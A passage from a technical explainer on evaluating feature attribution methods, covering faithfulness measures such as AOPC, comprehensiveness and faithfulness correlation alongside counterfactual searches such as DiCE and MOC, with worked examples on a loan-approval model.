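A stronger applicant, with income 3, debt −2 and average tenure, has a logit of 6.1 and an approval probability of 0.998. Income contributes 3.6 logits, three times as much as for the first applicant, but resetting it lowers the probability by only 0.074, about a third as much. Resetting debt lowers the probability by 0.014. Resetting both lowers it by 0.375, more than four times the sum of the separate drops. A probability-based test that removes one feature at a time would make both features look unimportant, because either one alone keeps the probability above 0.92.

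Saturation also distorts averages over many inputs. When a prediction is confident, removing a single feature usually lowers the probability only slightly, so scores close to zero will look accurate. An almost uninformative attribution could therefore have a low average infidelity on a dataset full of confident predictions.

With more than two classes, a class's logit and probability can move in opposite directions. Suppose a network outputs logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes, and an edit changes these to 1.5, −1 and −1. The first class's logit falls by 0.5, but its probability rises from 0.665 to 0.859 because the other two logits fall further.

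Shanklin and colleagues allow either a probability or a logit as the model's score, while Sarpong and Commey use the logit for models with several classes. The best default is the scale on which the attribution method computed its scores, since a mismatch can make a correct list fail. But if a bank tells applicants how many percentage points each factor lowered their chance of approval, it should test the scores as probabilities, and logit contributions would be wrong for this purpose even if they were exact.

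### Predicting amounts up to a common scale

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) propose faithfulness correlation in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. The evaluator chooses a baseline and a subset size, then draws random subsets of that size. For each subset S, the test records the sum of the scores and the drop in output when the features in S move to the baseline:

faithfulness correlation = corr(sum of scores in S, f(x) − f(x with S at baseline))

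The result is a Pearson correlation between −1 and 1, and higher is better. In the loan model, the logit contributions correlate with the probability drops at 0.99 for single features and 0.996 for pairs. Correlation doesn't depend on units, so the unit mismatch that gave these contributions a poor infidelity score hardly matters here. The correct slopes get only 0.41 for single features, because the test is designed for contributions.

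Bhatt and colleagues want the drop to be proportional to the sum of the scores, but a correlation can be perfect without proportionality. Since every subset has the same size, adding a constant to every score adds the same amount to every sum and leaves the correlation unchanged. Adding 1 to each of the loan contributions gives 2.2, 1.5 and 0.6, and the correlation is still 0.99 even though tenure now has the wrong sign. A high faithfulness correlation therefore doesn't show that an attribution would pass a direction test. If the subsets varied in size, the added constant would change the correlation.

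Bhatt and colleagues also acknowledge that a random sample of subsets may give an inaccurate estimate. The correlation is undefined if every feature has the same score, because the sums don't vary.

### Checking only the order

Edin and colleagues describe monotonicity as a measure of whether higher scores correspond to larger changes in the output. A simple version removes each feature separately and calculates the rank correlation between the scores and the drops in output, where 1 means both give the same order. The loan model's contributions get 1 on both the logit and probability scales. In a two-class model, the probability rises whenever the logit does, so converting one into the other can't change the order of the drops.

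Deletion and insertion curves apply the edits cumulatively. Sarpong and Commey describe the version for images by Petsiuk and colleagues, in which deletion removes features from the highest score to the lowest and records the prediction after each step. A good ranking makes the prediction fall quickly, so the area under the curve should be small. Insertion starts from a baseline such as a blurred image and restores features in the same order, so a good ranking should give a large area.

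For the loan applicant, the order is income, debt, tenure. The deletion curve runs through probabilities of 0.858, 0.646, 0.525 and 0.622. With the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1, the area under it is 0.637, the smallest for any of the six possible orders. The curve rises at the end because tenure counted against the applicant. It never falls below 0.5, so the class never changes. Starting from the average applicant, the insertion curve runs through 0.622, 0.846, 0.900 and 0.858, with an area of 0.829.

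The ranking of features depends on how the evaluator treats negative scores. Sarpong and Commey rank features by the absolute size of their scores, which puts a feature that counts strongly against the class near the top. Deleting that feature raises the class's probability, so an exact attribution can get a poor deletion score. Ranking by signed score avoids this problem.

A related measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averages the drops along the deletion curve. For N features,

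AOPC = (1/N) × sum over k of [f(x) − f(x without the first k features)]

The score for the loan contributions is (0.212 + 0.333 + 0.236)/3 = 0.260. The original version, which Samek and colleagues developed for images, also counts the starting point as a step with a drop of zero, which would lower the score to 0.195. Published scores are therefore comparable only if they were calculated with the same formula.

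Comprehensiveness and ERASER sufficiency examine a selected set of features R, often those with the highest scores. DeYoung and colleagues introduced both for ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Shanklin and colleagues give the definitions, where p is the probability of the originally predicted class:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

ERASER sufficiency = p(x) − p(x with only R)

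Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important features should lower the probability of the predicted class. ERASER sufficiency should be low, because those features alone should support the prediction. If R contains only the applicant's income, comprehensiveness is 0.212 and ERASER sufficiency is 0.013. Adding debt to R changes them to 0.333 and −0.042. The second value is negative because R leaves out tenure, which counted against the applicant. If lower sufficiency is always better, this set scores better than one that reproduces the original probability exactly. Leaving out evidence against the predicted class would then improve the score.

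DeYoung and colleagues also calculate comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words, then average the results for each measure. Edin and colleagues instead define both as AOPC over every step, removing the highest-scoring features first for comprehensiveness and the lowest-scoring first for sufficiency.

### How far the tests agree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, ERASER sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each prefer a different attribution of the same prediction. Their model has four features and an output of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions, using the two highest scores as R:

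| Scores | Infidelity (low is better) | ERASER sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first attribution predicts every single-feature drop exactly. But removing the third and fourth features together lowers the output by 19, while removing them separately lowers it by only 2 and 1. As a pair, they have the best comprehensiveness, even though the first attribution gives them the lowest scores. The reversals don't depend on the scale of the output, since dividing the output and all the scores by 20 would turn the output into a probability without changing any ranking.

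Such disagreements also occur in practice. Sarpong and Commey summarise an earlier study by Tomsett and colleagues, who found only weak correlations between several popular faithfulness measures. The method that one measure ranked highest often came last on another, and some results depended heavily on settings that the original publications had not documented. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different measures and reporting where they disagree.

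Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) provide recent figures in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. They trained logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost (another tree ensemble) on 32 datasets. They explained up to five inputs per class that all three models had classified correctly, and another five that all three had misclassified, using LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation. Kernel SHAP estimates SHAP contributions from a sample of masked inputs, and feature ablation records the change in output when one feature is set to its mean.

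They used two faithfulness measures. Faithfulness Estimate compares the attribution scores with how much the output changes when features are perturbed, and runs from −1 to 1. Selectivity removes features in ranked order, like a deletion curve, and lower values are better. The table gives the range of average results across ten bands of model performance, using only inputs that every model classified correctly.

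| Method | Faithfulness Estimate (high is better) | Selectivity (low is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 |
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.30 to 0.63 |

Faithfulness Estimate separates the methods clearly, with feature ablation ahead of LIME by at least 0.64 in every band. On Selectivity, no two methods differ by more than about 0.04 in any band. Kernel SHAP does better than LIME on Faithfulness Estimate in all ten bands but worse on Selectivity in eight, although the Selectivity margins are small enough that the order on that measure may mean little.

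Feature ablation's lead is partly circular because, as Pereira and colleagues point out, the method and Faithfulness Estimate use similar perturbations. Similarly, the single-feature drops in the loan model get zero infidelity when the test repeats the same removals. LIME's and Kernel SHAP's results may also reflect their settings, since both used only 200 perturbed samples per input and one dataset had 1,776 features.

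Changing a measure's settings can matter more than switching to another measure. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) compares eight configurations of three attribution methods on three datasets, with three models for each. One of the methods is the paper's own, which scores a feature by how much fixing its value reduces the variation in the model's output near the input. The paper uses two versions of faithfulness correlation, a standard one and one labelled "black", which probably uses zeros as the baseline.

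Kernel SHAP with absent features drawn from the data had the best average rank on the standard version (2.13) and the worst on the "black" version (6.63). One LIME configuration moved from 6.50 on the standard version to 3.13 on the "black" version, the best rank there. Across the eight configurations, the average ranks on the two versions have a Spearman correlation of −0.76, compared with about 0.93 between standard faithfulness correlation and standard Faithfulness Estimate. Eight configurations of only three methods are a small sample, but the reversal is large. Gajewski and colleagues also tuned the measures' settings to get a suitable spread of scores, which makes it harder to know how the methods would compare under settings fixed in advance.

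### Comparing explanations of different models

Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that used AOPC to compare the explanations of different models. They show that this comparison can fail even when every attribution is exact. Two linear models each have four features and output 1 for the same input. The features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Exact attributions get a comprehensiveness score of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second depends more heavily on one feature.

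Interactions between features also affect the range of possible AOPC scores. Edin and colleagues built one model that needs only one feature from each of two pairs, and another that needs both features in each pair. AOPC can range from 0.325 to 0.6 in the first model and from 0.65 to 0.925 in the second, so the worst feature order in the second model scores higher than the best order in the first.

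Their solution is to rescale each result by the lowest and highest values that any feature order could produce for the same model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both linear models then get 1 for comprehensiveness. For the loan applicant, the limits are 0.069 and 0.260, so the contributions' modest-looking score of 0.260 also becomes 1. Finding the exact limits requires trying all N! orders, which is impractical beyond about a dozen features. For longer inputs, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds orders one feature at a time and keeps only the most promising at each step.

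The experiments covered twelve language models and eight attribution methods on five text datasets. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw result of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model but far below it for the second. The table shows how closely the rankings before and after normalisation agree on longer texts, measured by Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order.

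| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: ranking models | Comprehensiveness: ranking methods | Sufficiency: ranking models | Sufficiency: ranking methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News articles | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

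Normalisation usually changes the ranking of models more than the ranking of methods. For a single model and input, it can't change the ranking of methods, because every method's result is rescaled in the same way. That ranking can change only when results are averaged across inputs, because normalisation gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range of possible results. On those inputs, the order of removal makes little difference to the output, so the extra weight could amplify unimportant differences between attributions.

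With a standard-sized language model and five orders kept at each step, beam search took about a minute for an input of 100 features and about ten minutes for 512. AG-News needed a thousand orders for stable limits, even though its texts were shorter than the Yelp and IMDB reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that some words in these articles affect the prediction only when the search removes them together, but they did not test this.

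Large differences between models remained after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method got a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB reviews. Edin and colleagues suggest that the attribution methods' simplifying assumptions, such as that features act independently, may fit the RoBERTa model less well.

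## Finding an edit that changes the predicted class

A counterfactual search looks for the smallest edit that produces a desired output, whereas a probability-shift test measures how far a given edit moves the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with £45,000.

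A search needs the original input, a target class, a distance for measuring the size of an edit, and any constraints on what may change. For the loan model, we can work out the answers by hand.

### How far the loan applicant is from a refusal

The applicant has a logit of 1.8, and the class changes when the logit falls below 0. Each unit of income adds 1.2 to the logit, so changing income alone flips the class if income falls by more than 1.8/1.2 = 1.5. Changing debt alone flips it if debt rises by more than 1.8. Changing tenure alone cannot flip it, because tenure would have to fall by more than 4.5, to below −5.5, and its lowest possible value is −3.

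Changing all three features together gives a shorter route to the boundary. The straight-line distance is shortest when each feature changes in proportion to its weight, and is then 1.8/√(1.2² + 1.0² + 0.4²) = 1.12. The table shows where each route meets the boundary. The Manhattan distance adds up the sizes of the separate changes.

| Features changed | Change | Straight-line distance | Manhattan distance |
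|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Debt | +1.8 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Tenure (out of range) | −4.5 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| All three | −0.83, +0.69, −0.28 | 1.12 | 1.80 |

The nearest counterfactual therefore depends on the distance. By straight-line distance it changes all three features, and by Manhattan distance it changes only income.

The relative sizes of these distances depend on the weights, not the contributions. The applicant's short tenure already counts against approval, yet the joint edit shortens it further. The difference is clearer if the applicant's income is 0.1, which gives income the smallest contribution and lowers the logit to 0.72. A refusal then requires income to fall by 0.6, debt to rise by 0.72 or tenure to fall by 1.8, so the smallest single-feature edit changes the feature with the smallest contribution.

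### Balancing the target against the distance

Most models have no formula for the nearest boundary. Wachter and colleagues search for it with the same kind of optimiser that trains a neural network, but they hold the model's weights fixed and adjust the input instead. For an original input x, they look for the edited input x′ that solves

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

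Here f(x′) is the model's score for the edited input and y′ is the target score. The squared term penalises missing the target, and d penalises moving away from the original. λ sets the relative weight of the two penalties. In practice, the search finds the best x′ for one value of λ, increases λ, and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

The table shows this process for the loan model, with only income changing. The score is the logit, the target is 0 and the distance is the Manhattan distance.

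| λ | Fall in income | Logit | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.800 | 0.858 |
| 1 | 1.153 | 0.417 | 0.603 |
| 10 | 1.465 | 0.042 | 0.510 |
| 100 | 1.497 | 0.004 | 0.501 |

When λ is 0.1, any edit raises the distance penalty more than it lowers the other penalty, so the search leaves the input unchanged. Larger values of λ bring the applicant closer to the boundary, but never across it. A search that targets the threshold exactly can therefore end without changing the class.

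For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest a Manhattan distance that divides each feature's change by that feature's median absolute deviation, the median distance of its values from their median. A change of a given size therefore adds less to the distance in features that vary widely. Minimizing the Manhattan distance also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the result easier to read.

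"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" shows the effect of the distance with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their previous grade average, entrance exam score and race. One student has a predicted score of 0.54, and the search looks for an input that would score 0, the average.

| Distance | Previous grade average | Entrance exam |
|---|---|---|
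| Original values | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| Squared straight-line distance, unscaled | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared straight-line distance, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Manhattan distance, scaled by median absolute deviation | 3.7 | 32.4 |

The unscaled distance gives one grade point the same weight as one exam point, although grades have a much narrower range, and the search returns an impossible negative grade. The model and the student are the same in every row.

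The optimiser can also stop at an edit that is better than similar edits but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting inputs and keep the best result. One query can confirm that an edit changes the class, but for a complex model it does not confirm that no smaller edit would.

### Asking for several answers

A single counterfactual may be of little use to the person who receives it, for example if it requires a change that the person can't make. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduce DiCE, a method that searches for k counterfactuals at once. It minimises

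average class penalty + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × diversity

The diversity term stops the search from returning the same edit several times. It is the determinant of a matrix of pairwise similarities, where two counterfactuals at distance D have a similarity of 1/(1 + D). For k = 2, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², so diversity is 0 for two identical counterfactuals and 0.75 for two at distance 1. The default weight is 1 for the diversity term and 0.5 for the distance term.

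DiCE lets users limit a feature to a range or keep it fixed. After the search, it restores numerical features that changed only slightly to their original values, as long as the class stays changed, so that each counterfactual changes fewer features.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 inputs from each of four datasets on income, credit and bail. Almost all its counterfactuals were distinct and changed the class, even when they requested ten for each input. With ten requested on the bail data, the next best method returned mostly duplicates or edits that failed to change the class. DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original inputs, however, because they can't all be diverse and stay close to the nearest solution. In later work by Mothilal and Tan on hospital triage, the share of DiCE's counterfactuals that were valid fell from 99 to 68 per cent across five settings, probably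 as the number requested rose. The share stayed at 96 per cent or above on three other datasets.

The original DiCE method follows gradients, which are useless in a random forest because the forest's output doesn't change between cut-points. The software therefore also offers random sampling, a genetic algorithm and a lookup of suitable data points, as InterpretML's *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model* shows.

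### Removing evidence from text

In text, an edit can simply remove words. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, apply this idea to a system that keeps advertisements off objectionable web pages. They define an explanation as a set of words that meets three conditions:

- every word in the set appears in the document;
- removing the whole set changes the class;
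- removing only part of the set does not.

For one page that the classifier labelled as adult content, the set had six words, including "welcome" and "enter". Those two look harmless, but adult sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age before entering. The full set changed the class to "non-adult", but no smaller part of it did.

Removing a word sets its value to zero, so the search only has to choose which words to remove. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, Mazzine Barbosa De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) describes the search as greedy, meaning that it builds the set of words step by step, guided by the effect on the classifier's score. For a linear model, the search removes the words that add most to the score until the class changes. Interactions between words can mislead a greedy search. If either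 of two words is enough to keep the score high, removing just one leaves the score high, so the search may not discover that removing both would change the class.

A set that meets the conditions need not be the smallest such set in the document. For example, one strong word and a separate set of five weaker words would both count as explanations if removing either changes the class and removing only some of the five does not.

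Evidence removal may also find no explanation. In the loan model, the closest equivalent is resetting features to their means. Resetting income and debt together lowers the probability of approval the most, but only to 0.525, so no set of resets produces a refusal at a threshold of 0.5. If the bank raised the threshold to 0.55, the pair would become an explanation, because resetting both would produce a refusal and resetting either alone would not. The search by distance succeeds at both thresholds because it can move a feature beyond its mean.

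### Judging a counterfactual

Researchers judge counterfactuals by several standards, which Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023), in *counterfactuals*, set out for a software package of the same name.

An edited input is **valid** if it receives the desired prediction. When a user requests several edited inputs, Mothilal and colleagues measure the share of requested inputs that are valid and distinct.

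**Proximity** means closeness to the original input. For data that mix numbers and categories, Dandl and colleagues measure it with the Gower distance. This divides each numerical change by the feature's range, counts each changed category as 1, and averages over all features.

A **sparse** edit changes few features, and the fewer the better. Sparse edits are often close to the original input, but not always. In the loan model, the joint edit changes three features, yet by straight-line distance it is closer than the edit that changes only income.

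**Plausibility** means that the edited input resembles real data. Dandl and colleagues measure it by the distance from the edited input to the nearest training examples. An input can be close to the original and still be implausible, and in images, an edit too small to see may change the class. Searches that edit features independently can also produce combinations that make no sense, such as a person who gains a degree and becomes younger.

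A related standard is actionability, or whether a person could make the change. It matters for advice to an applicant but not for checking an attribution. If changing a person's birthplace in the input would change the class, the model depends on birthplace, even though nobody can change where they were born.

The standards conflict, and methods balance them differently. WhatIf, one of the methods in the package, returns the nearest existing data point with a different class, which is realistic but may be far away. NICE starts from a similar data point and copies its values into the original one feature at a time until the prediction changes. This usually gives a closer answer but may create a combination of values that never occurred in the data. MOC returns every candidate that no other candidate matches or beats on all the standards, and the user chooses among them.

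### Why the search needs probabilities

The search succeeds when the predicted class changes, but until then the class doesn't show whether an edit is making progress. Resetting the loan applicant's income to its mean, for example, leaves the class unchanged, and only the fall in probability shows that the edit brings a refusal closer. Most searches therefore use the probability or the logit until they reach the boundary. WhatIf is an exception because it only looks up data points and compares their classes.

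Many searches also require the result to clear the threshold by a margin. DiCE's class penalty is max(0, 1 − logit) when the target is the positive class and max(0, 1 + logit) when it is the negative class. The penalty reaches zero only one logit beyond the boundary, where the target class has a probability of 0.731. Mothilal and colleagues chose it because penalizing any probability below 1 would push the search towards needlessly large edits. The step that undoes small changes checks only the predicted class, so it can erase the margin.

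Setting a target range for the predicted probability specifies how far past the decision threshold an edit must go. In an example by Dandl and colleagues, a random forest gave a credit applicant a 38.2 per cent probability of being a good risk. They used MOC to search for edits that would raise this to between 60 and 100 per cent without changing age or length of employment. An edit that raised it to 55 per cent would count as invalid, although it would change the class at a threshold of 0.5. MOC returned 82 candidates, of which 40 reached the range. The first three listed changed only the loan amount, from 12,680 to between 6,435 and 7,460, and raised the probability to about 68 to 70 per cent.

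The same margin lengthens every route in the loan model.

| Required result | Highest logit allowed | Fall in income alone | Shortest joint change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, no margin | 0 | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| Probability of refusal at least 0.6 | −0.41 | 1.84 | 1.37 |
| DiCE's penalty reaches zero | −1 | 2.33 | 1.74 |

A target score can also be too weak to guarantee a change of class. Wachter and colleagues searched for inputs that would give women in a diabetes dataset a risk score of 0.5, and the three counterfactuals they print all score 0.51. If the threshold is 0.5, a score of 0.51 changes the class only for women who originally scored below 0.5. Before using counterfactuals to check an attribution, an evaluator should check the predicted class of each one and report how far its score is from the threshold.

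### What a counterfactual leaves out

A counterfactual lists the features that changed, but a feature missing from the list may still affect the prediction. Lowering the loan applicant's income by just over 1.5 causes a refusal without changing debt, but debt has a weight of −1.0, so changing debt alone could also cause a refusal.

Wachter and colleagues found the same problem in the law school model. When they restricted race to the dataset's two categories, the search always changed the race of the two black students among their five examples, which showed that the prediction depended on race. It never changed the race of the three white students. Someone who saw only the white students' counterfactuals might conclude that the model ignored race. Wachter and colleagues warn against that inference because a counterfactual shows only some of the features a decision depends on.

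A counterfactual also does not rank the features it changes. In the joint edit to the loan application, the sizes of the changes happen to give the right order because every feature has the same scale. If income were in pounds and tenure in years, the sizes would not be comparable. Meulemeester and colleagues give the example of a credit card applicant who would be accepted if her age were 28 instead of 20 and her salary $4,000 instead of $1,200. The sizes of these two changes do not show which one affects the model's prediction more.

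### Turning counterfactuals into importance scores

One way to rank features is to generate many counterfactuals and count how often each feature changes. DiCE's software does this, and InterpretML's *Estimating local and global feature importance scores using DiCE* interprets the share of counterfactuals that change a feature as a measure of how necessary that feature is to the prediction. In the tutorial's example, a random forest places a 37-year-old salesman in the higher income group. The tutorial uses random search to generate ten counterfactuals for him in each of three separate runs.

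| Feature | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Marital status | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Age | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Weekly hours | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Education ties for first place in the first run and never changes in the third. The first run used a different setting for restoring small changes, but the second and third used the same settings and still gave different results for education. Ten random counterfactuals are too few for a stable ranking. Mothilal and Tan found that scores were much more stable when they varied the weight on diversity, with correlations above 0.96 between the resulting scores on every dataset. That result applies only to the diversity weight, so it does not show that a small random sample is reliable.

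The count can also include changes that had no effect on the class. One counterfactual from the first run changes the salesman's race and cuts his working week to 4 hours. In the third run, cutting the week to 7 hours was enough by itself to change the class, so the change of race was probably unnecessary, but it still gave race a score of 0.1. The published scores for a 17-year-old in the same tutorial include one example, out of ten, that did not change the class.

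Even a perfect search can give uninformative counts. The nearest joint edit to the loan application changes all three features, so each would score 1. Under the Manhattan distance, income would score 1 and the others 0. Neither set of scores matches the model's weights, which lie between these extremes.

CounterShapley, which Meulemeester and colleagues propose, takes a single counterfactual and divides the change in the model's score among the changed features. It averages over every possible order of the changes, as SHAP does, but runs from the original input to the counterfactual instead of from an average prediction to the input. The results add up to

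f(counterfactual) − f(original)

For the credit card applicant, the score rises from 0.2 to 0.95. Salary receives 53.3 per cent of the rise, or 0.40, and age receives 46.7 per cent, or 0.35. The computation needed for exact Shapley values doubles with each changed feature, but sparse counterfactuals change few features. Meulemeester and colleagues also offer a faster version that makes the most effective change first, then the most effective remaining one, and credits each with the rise it produces. If the features interact, the credit each one receives depends on the order of the changes.

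In the loan model, the joint edit lowers the logit by 1.8. CounterShapley assigns 55 per cent of the fall to income, 38 per cent to debt and 6 per cent to tenure, and the split on the probability scale is almost the same. Income receives 100 per cent if the counterfactual changes only income, and nothing if it changes only debt. All three results are correct for their counterfactuals, so a report of CounterShapley scores should state the counterfactual, just as a report of contributions should state the baseline.

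*CID* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) instead generates two sets of counterfactuals, positive and negative, and ranks features by how much their distributions differ between the sets. Unlike a simple count, this ranking uses the values that features take, but it still depends on which counterfactuals the search finds.

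## Using class changes to score an attribution

A counterfactual search looks for any edit that changes the class. A flip test takes an attribution from another method and uses its feature ranking to choose which features to edit. Some flip tests remove the highest-ranked features. Others run a counterfactual search that can change only those features, or only the remaining ones.

### Removing features in ranked order

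Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, use two "decision flip" measures. The first removes only the top-ranked word from each text. For M texts,

top-feature flip rate = (number of texts whose class changes) / M

A high rate is good. The second measure removes words from the top of the ranking downwards until the class changes. If that takes k of a text's N words,

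flip fraction = average of k/N over the texts

A low fraction is good, because it means that the ranking put the decisive words near the top.

Both measures build on *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019), which tested attention weights as explanations of networks that classify reviews and questions. Serrano and Smith removed a word or sentence by setting its attention weight to zero and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1. They compared the effect of removing the highest-weighted item with that of removing a random one. Removing the highest-weighted item changed the class more often, but in 84 to 90 per cent of the documents in each dataset, neither removal changed it. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because the networks typically had ten or fewer sentences to weigh. This may be partly because several sentences often point to the same class, and any one of them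 is enough to produce it.

To test whole rankings, Serrano and Smith removed items in ranked order until the class changed. Ideally, they would have compared each ranking with the smallest set of items whose removal changes the class, but the number of sets to try doubles with every item, so they compared attention with other rankings instead. Removing items by attention often changed the class sooner than removing them in random order. However, for ten of the 16 networks that process words in context, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than attention on more than half of the test documents. This comparison can show that a ranking is poor, though the better ranking may still be far from the best possible one.

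Chrysostomou and Aletras deleted words from the text itself. On average across five datasets and five kinds of network, deleting the top-ranked word changed the predicted class in only a small share of cases, whichever ranking they used.

| Ranking | Additive attention | Dot-product attention |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Gradient | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| Attention × gradient | 11.7% | 8.2% |

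They then added a component to the networks that gives each word in the vocabulary its own weight, regardless of context. The best rates for attention × gradient rose to 14.0 and 12.6 per cent. But the component changes the model as well as the explanation, so the rates may have risen only because the new networks are easier to flip. Edin and colleagues found the same problem with using AOPC to compare explanations of different models. The averages also combine very different edits, since the texts range from about 20 words in one dataset to 2,180 in another.

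Even at a flip rate of 14 per cent, the class stays the same for six texts out of seven. Those texts score zero whether the top word is correct or irrelevant.

The loan applicant is a case of this kind, since no set of resets to the mean produces a refusal. The average applicant's logit is 0.5, so for a refusal the contributions left after a reset would have to add up to less than −0.5, and this applicant's only negative contribution is −0.4, from tenure. A search over values can find a refusal by lowering income to below −0.5, which reduces its contribution from +1.2 to less than −0.6.

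Resetting features to their means can change the class for applicants with a shorter tenure. The table gives the number of features that must be reset before the class changes. Every applicant in it has income at 1 and debt at −0.5.

| Order of removal | Tenure −1 | Tenure −2 | Tenure −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, tenure | never | 2 | 1 |
| Debt, income, tenure | never | 2 | 2 |
| Income, tenure, debt | never | never | 1 |

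At a tenure of −2, ranking debt first scores as well as ranking income first, although income contributes more than twice as much. Ranking the same exact contributions by absolute size gives the order income, tenure, debt, and resetting the features in that order never changes the class. Resetting tenure raises the logit by 0.8, which undoes most of the effect of resetting income.

Serrano and Smith exclude documents whose class never changes. If an evaluator did this separately for each ranking, the failure at a tenure of −2 would disappear from the average, and the rankings would no longer cover the same inputs. Reporting the share of inputs that never change class would avoid this.

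### Actual causes and but-for causes

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues search over feature values instead of removing features. They take their definitions from Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality, which deals with the causes of a particular event. Here the event is the predicted class, and its possible causes are the feature values.

A feature's value is a **but-for cause** of the class if changing that feature alone can change the class. It is an **actual cause** if changing the feature can change the class after some other features are set to new values, provided that those new values alone leave the class the same. A group of features can also be a cause, but only if no smaller part of the group is a cause.

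Their example has three features that are each 0 or 1. The model predicts class 1 when

0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ ≥ 0.5

If all three features are 1, the total is 0.6. Changing x₁ to 0 lowers the total to 0.2 and changes the class, so x₁ = 1 is a but-for cause. Changing x₂ to 0 lowers the total to exactly 0.5 and doesn't change the class, so x₂ = 1 is not a but-for cause. But if we first set x₃ to 0, the total is 0.5 and the class is still 1. Changing x₂ to 0 then lowers the total to 0.4 and changes the class, so x₂ = 1 is an actual cause. The same argument works for x₃.

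All three values are actual causes, so the definition alone can't rank them. The researchers therefore measure how often each condition holds. **Causal necessity** is how often changing the feature alone changes the class. **Causal sufficiency** is how often the class stays the same when the feature keeps its value and the others vary. This differs from ERASER sufficiency, which measures a drop in probability.

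We can calculate both by listing the eight possible inputs and weighting them equally. The classifier assigns class 1 to three of them: the one in which all features are 1, and the two in which x₁ and only one other feature are 1. The table also gives the exact SHAP scores for the class when all features are 1 and the baseline is all zeros.

| Feature | SHAP score | Causal necessity | Causal sufficiency |
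|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.67 | 1 | 0.75 |
| x₂ | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₃ | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For example, x₂ is 1 in two of the class-1 inputs, and changing it to 0 flips the class only when x₃ is 0, so its necessity is 0.5. No single feature has a causal sufficiency of 1, but x₁ and x₂ together do.

### Measuring necessity and sufficiency with a search

Real models have too many possible inputs to list, so Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues estimate the two quantities with counterfactual searches. They request n counterfactuals for each of N inputs and count the distinct ones that change the class:

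necessity = (number found when only this feature may change) / (n × N)

sufficiency = (number found when every feature may change − number found when this feature is fixed) / (n × N)

If fixing a feature doesn't make counterfactuals harder to find, its sufficiency is 0.

They tested the three highest-ranked features in LIME and SHAP explanations of 200 inputs from each dataset. They used both DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues on the three credit and income datasets, but only DiCE on the hospital data. They requested one to eight counterfactuals per input.

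| Dataset | Features | Necessity of top features | Sufficiency of top features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult-Income | 8 | Mostly low | Near 0 |
| German-Credit | 20 | Below 50%, often below 30% | Near 0 |
| LendingClub | 8 | Almost 100% for LIME's first feature if n = 1, lower for larger n | Below 20% with DiCE |
| Hospital admissions | 222 | LIME's third feature almost double its first or second | Near 0 |

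LendingClub differs because one feature, the lender's own seven-level grade for the loan, dominates. LIME ranked it first for 98 per cent of inputs and SHAP for 73 per cent. Higher-ranked features generally had higher necessity. The exceptions were LIME's second feature on Adult-Income, which was usually education, and its third on the hospital data, which was the triage nurse's urgency rating for about 26 per cent of patients.

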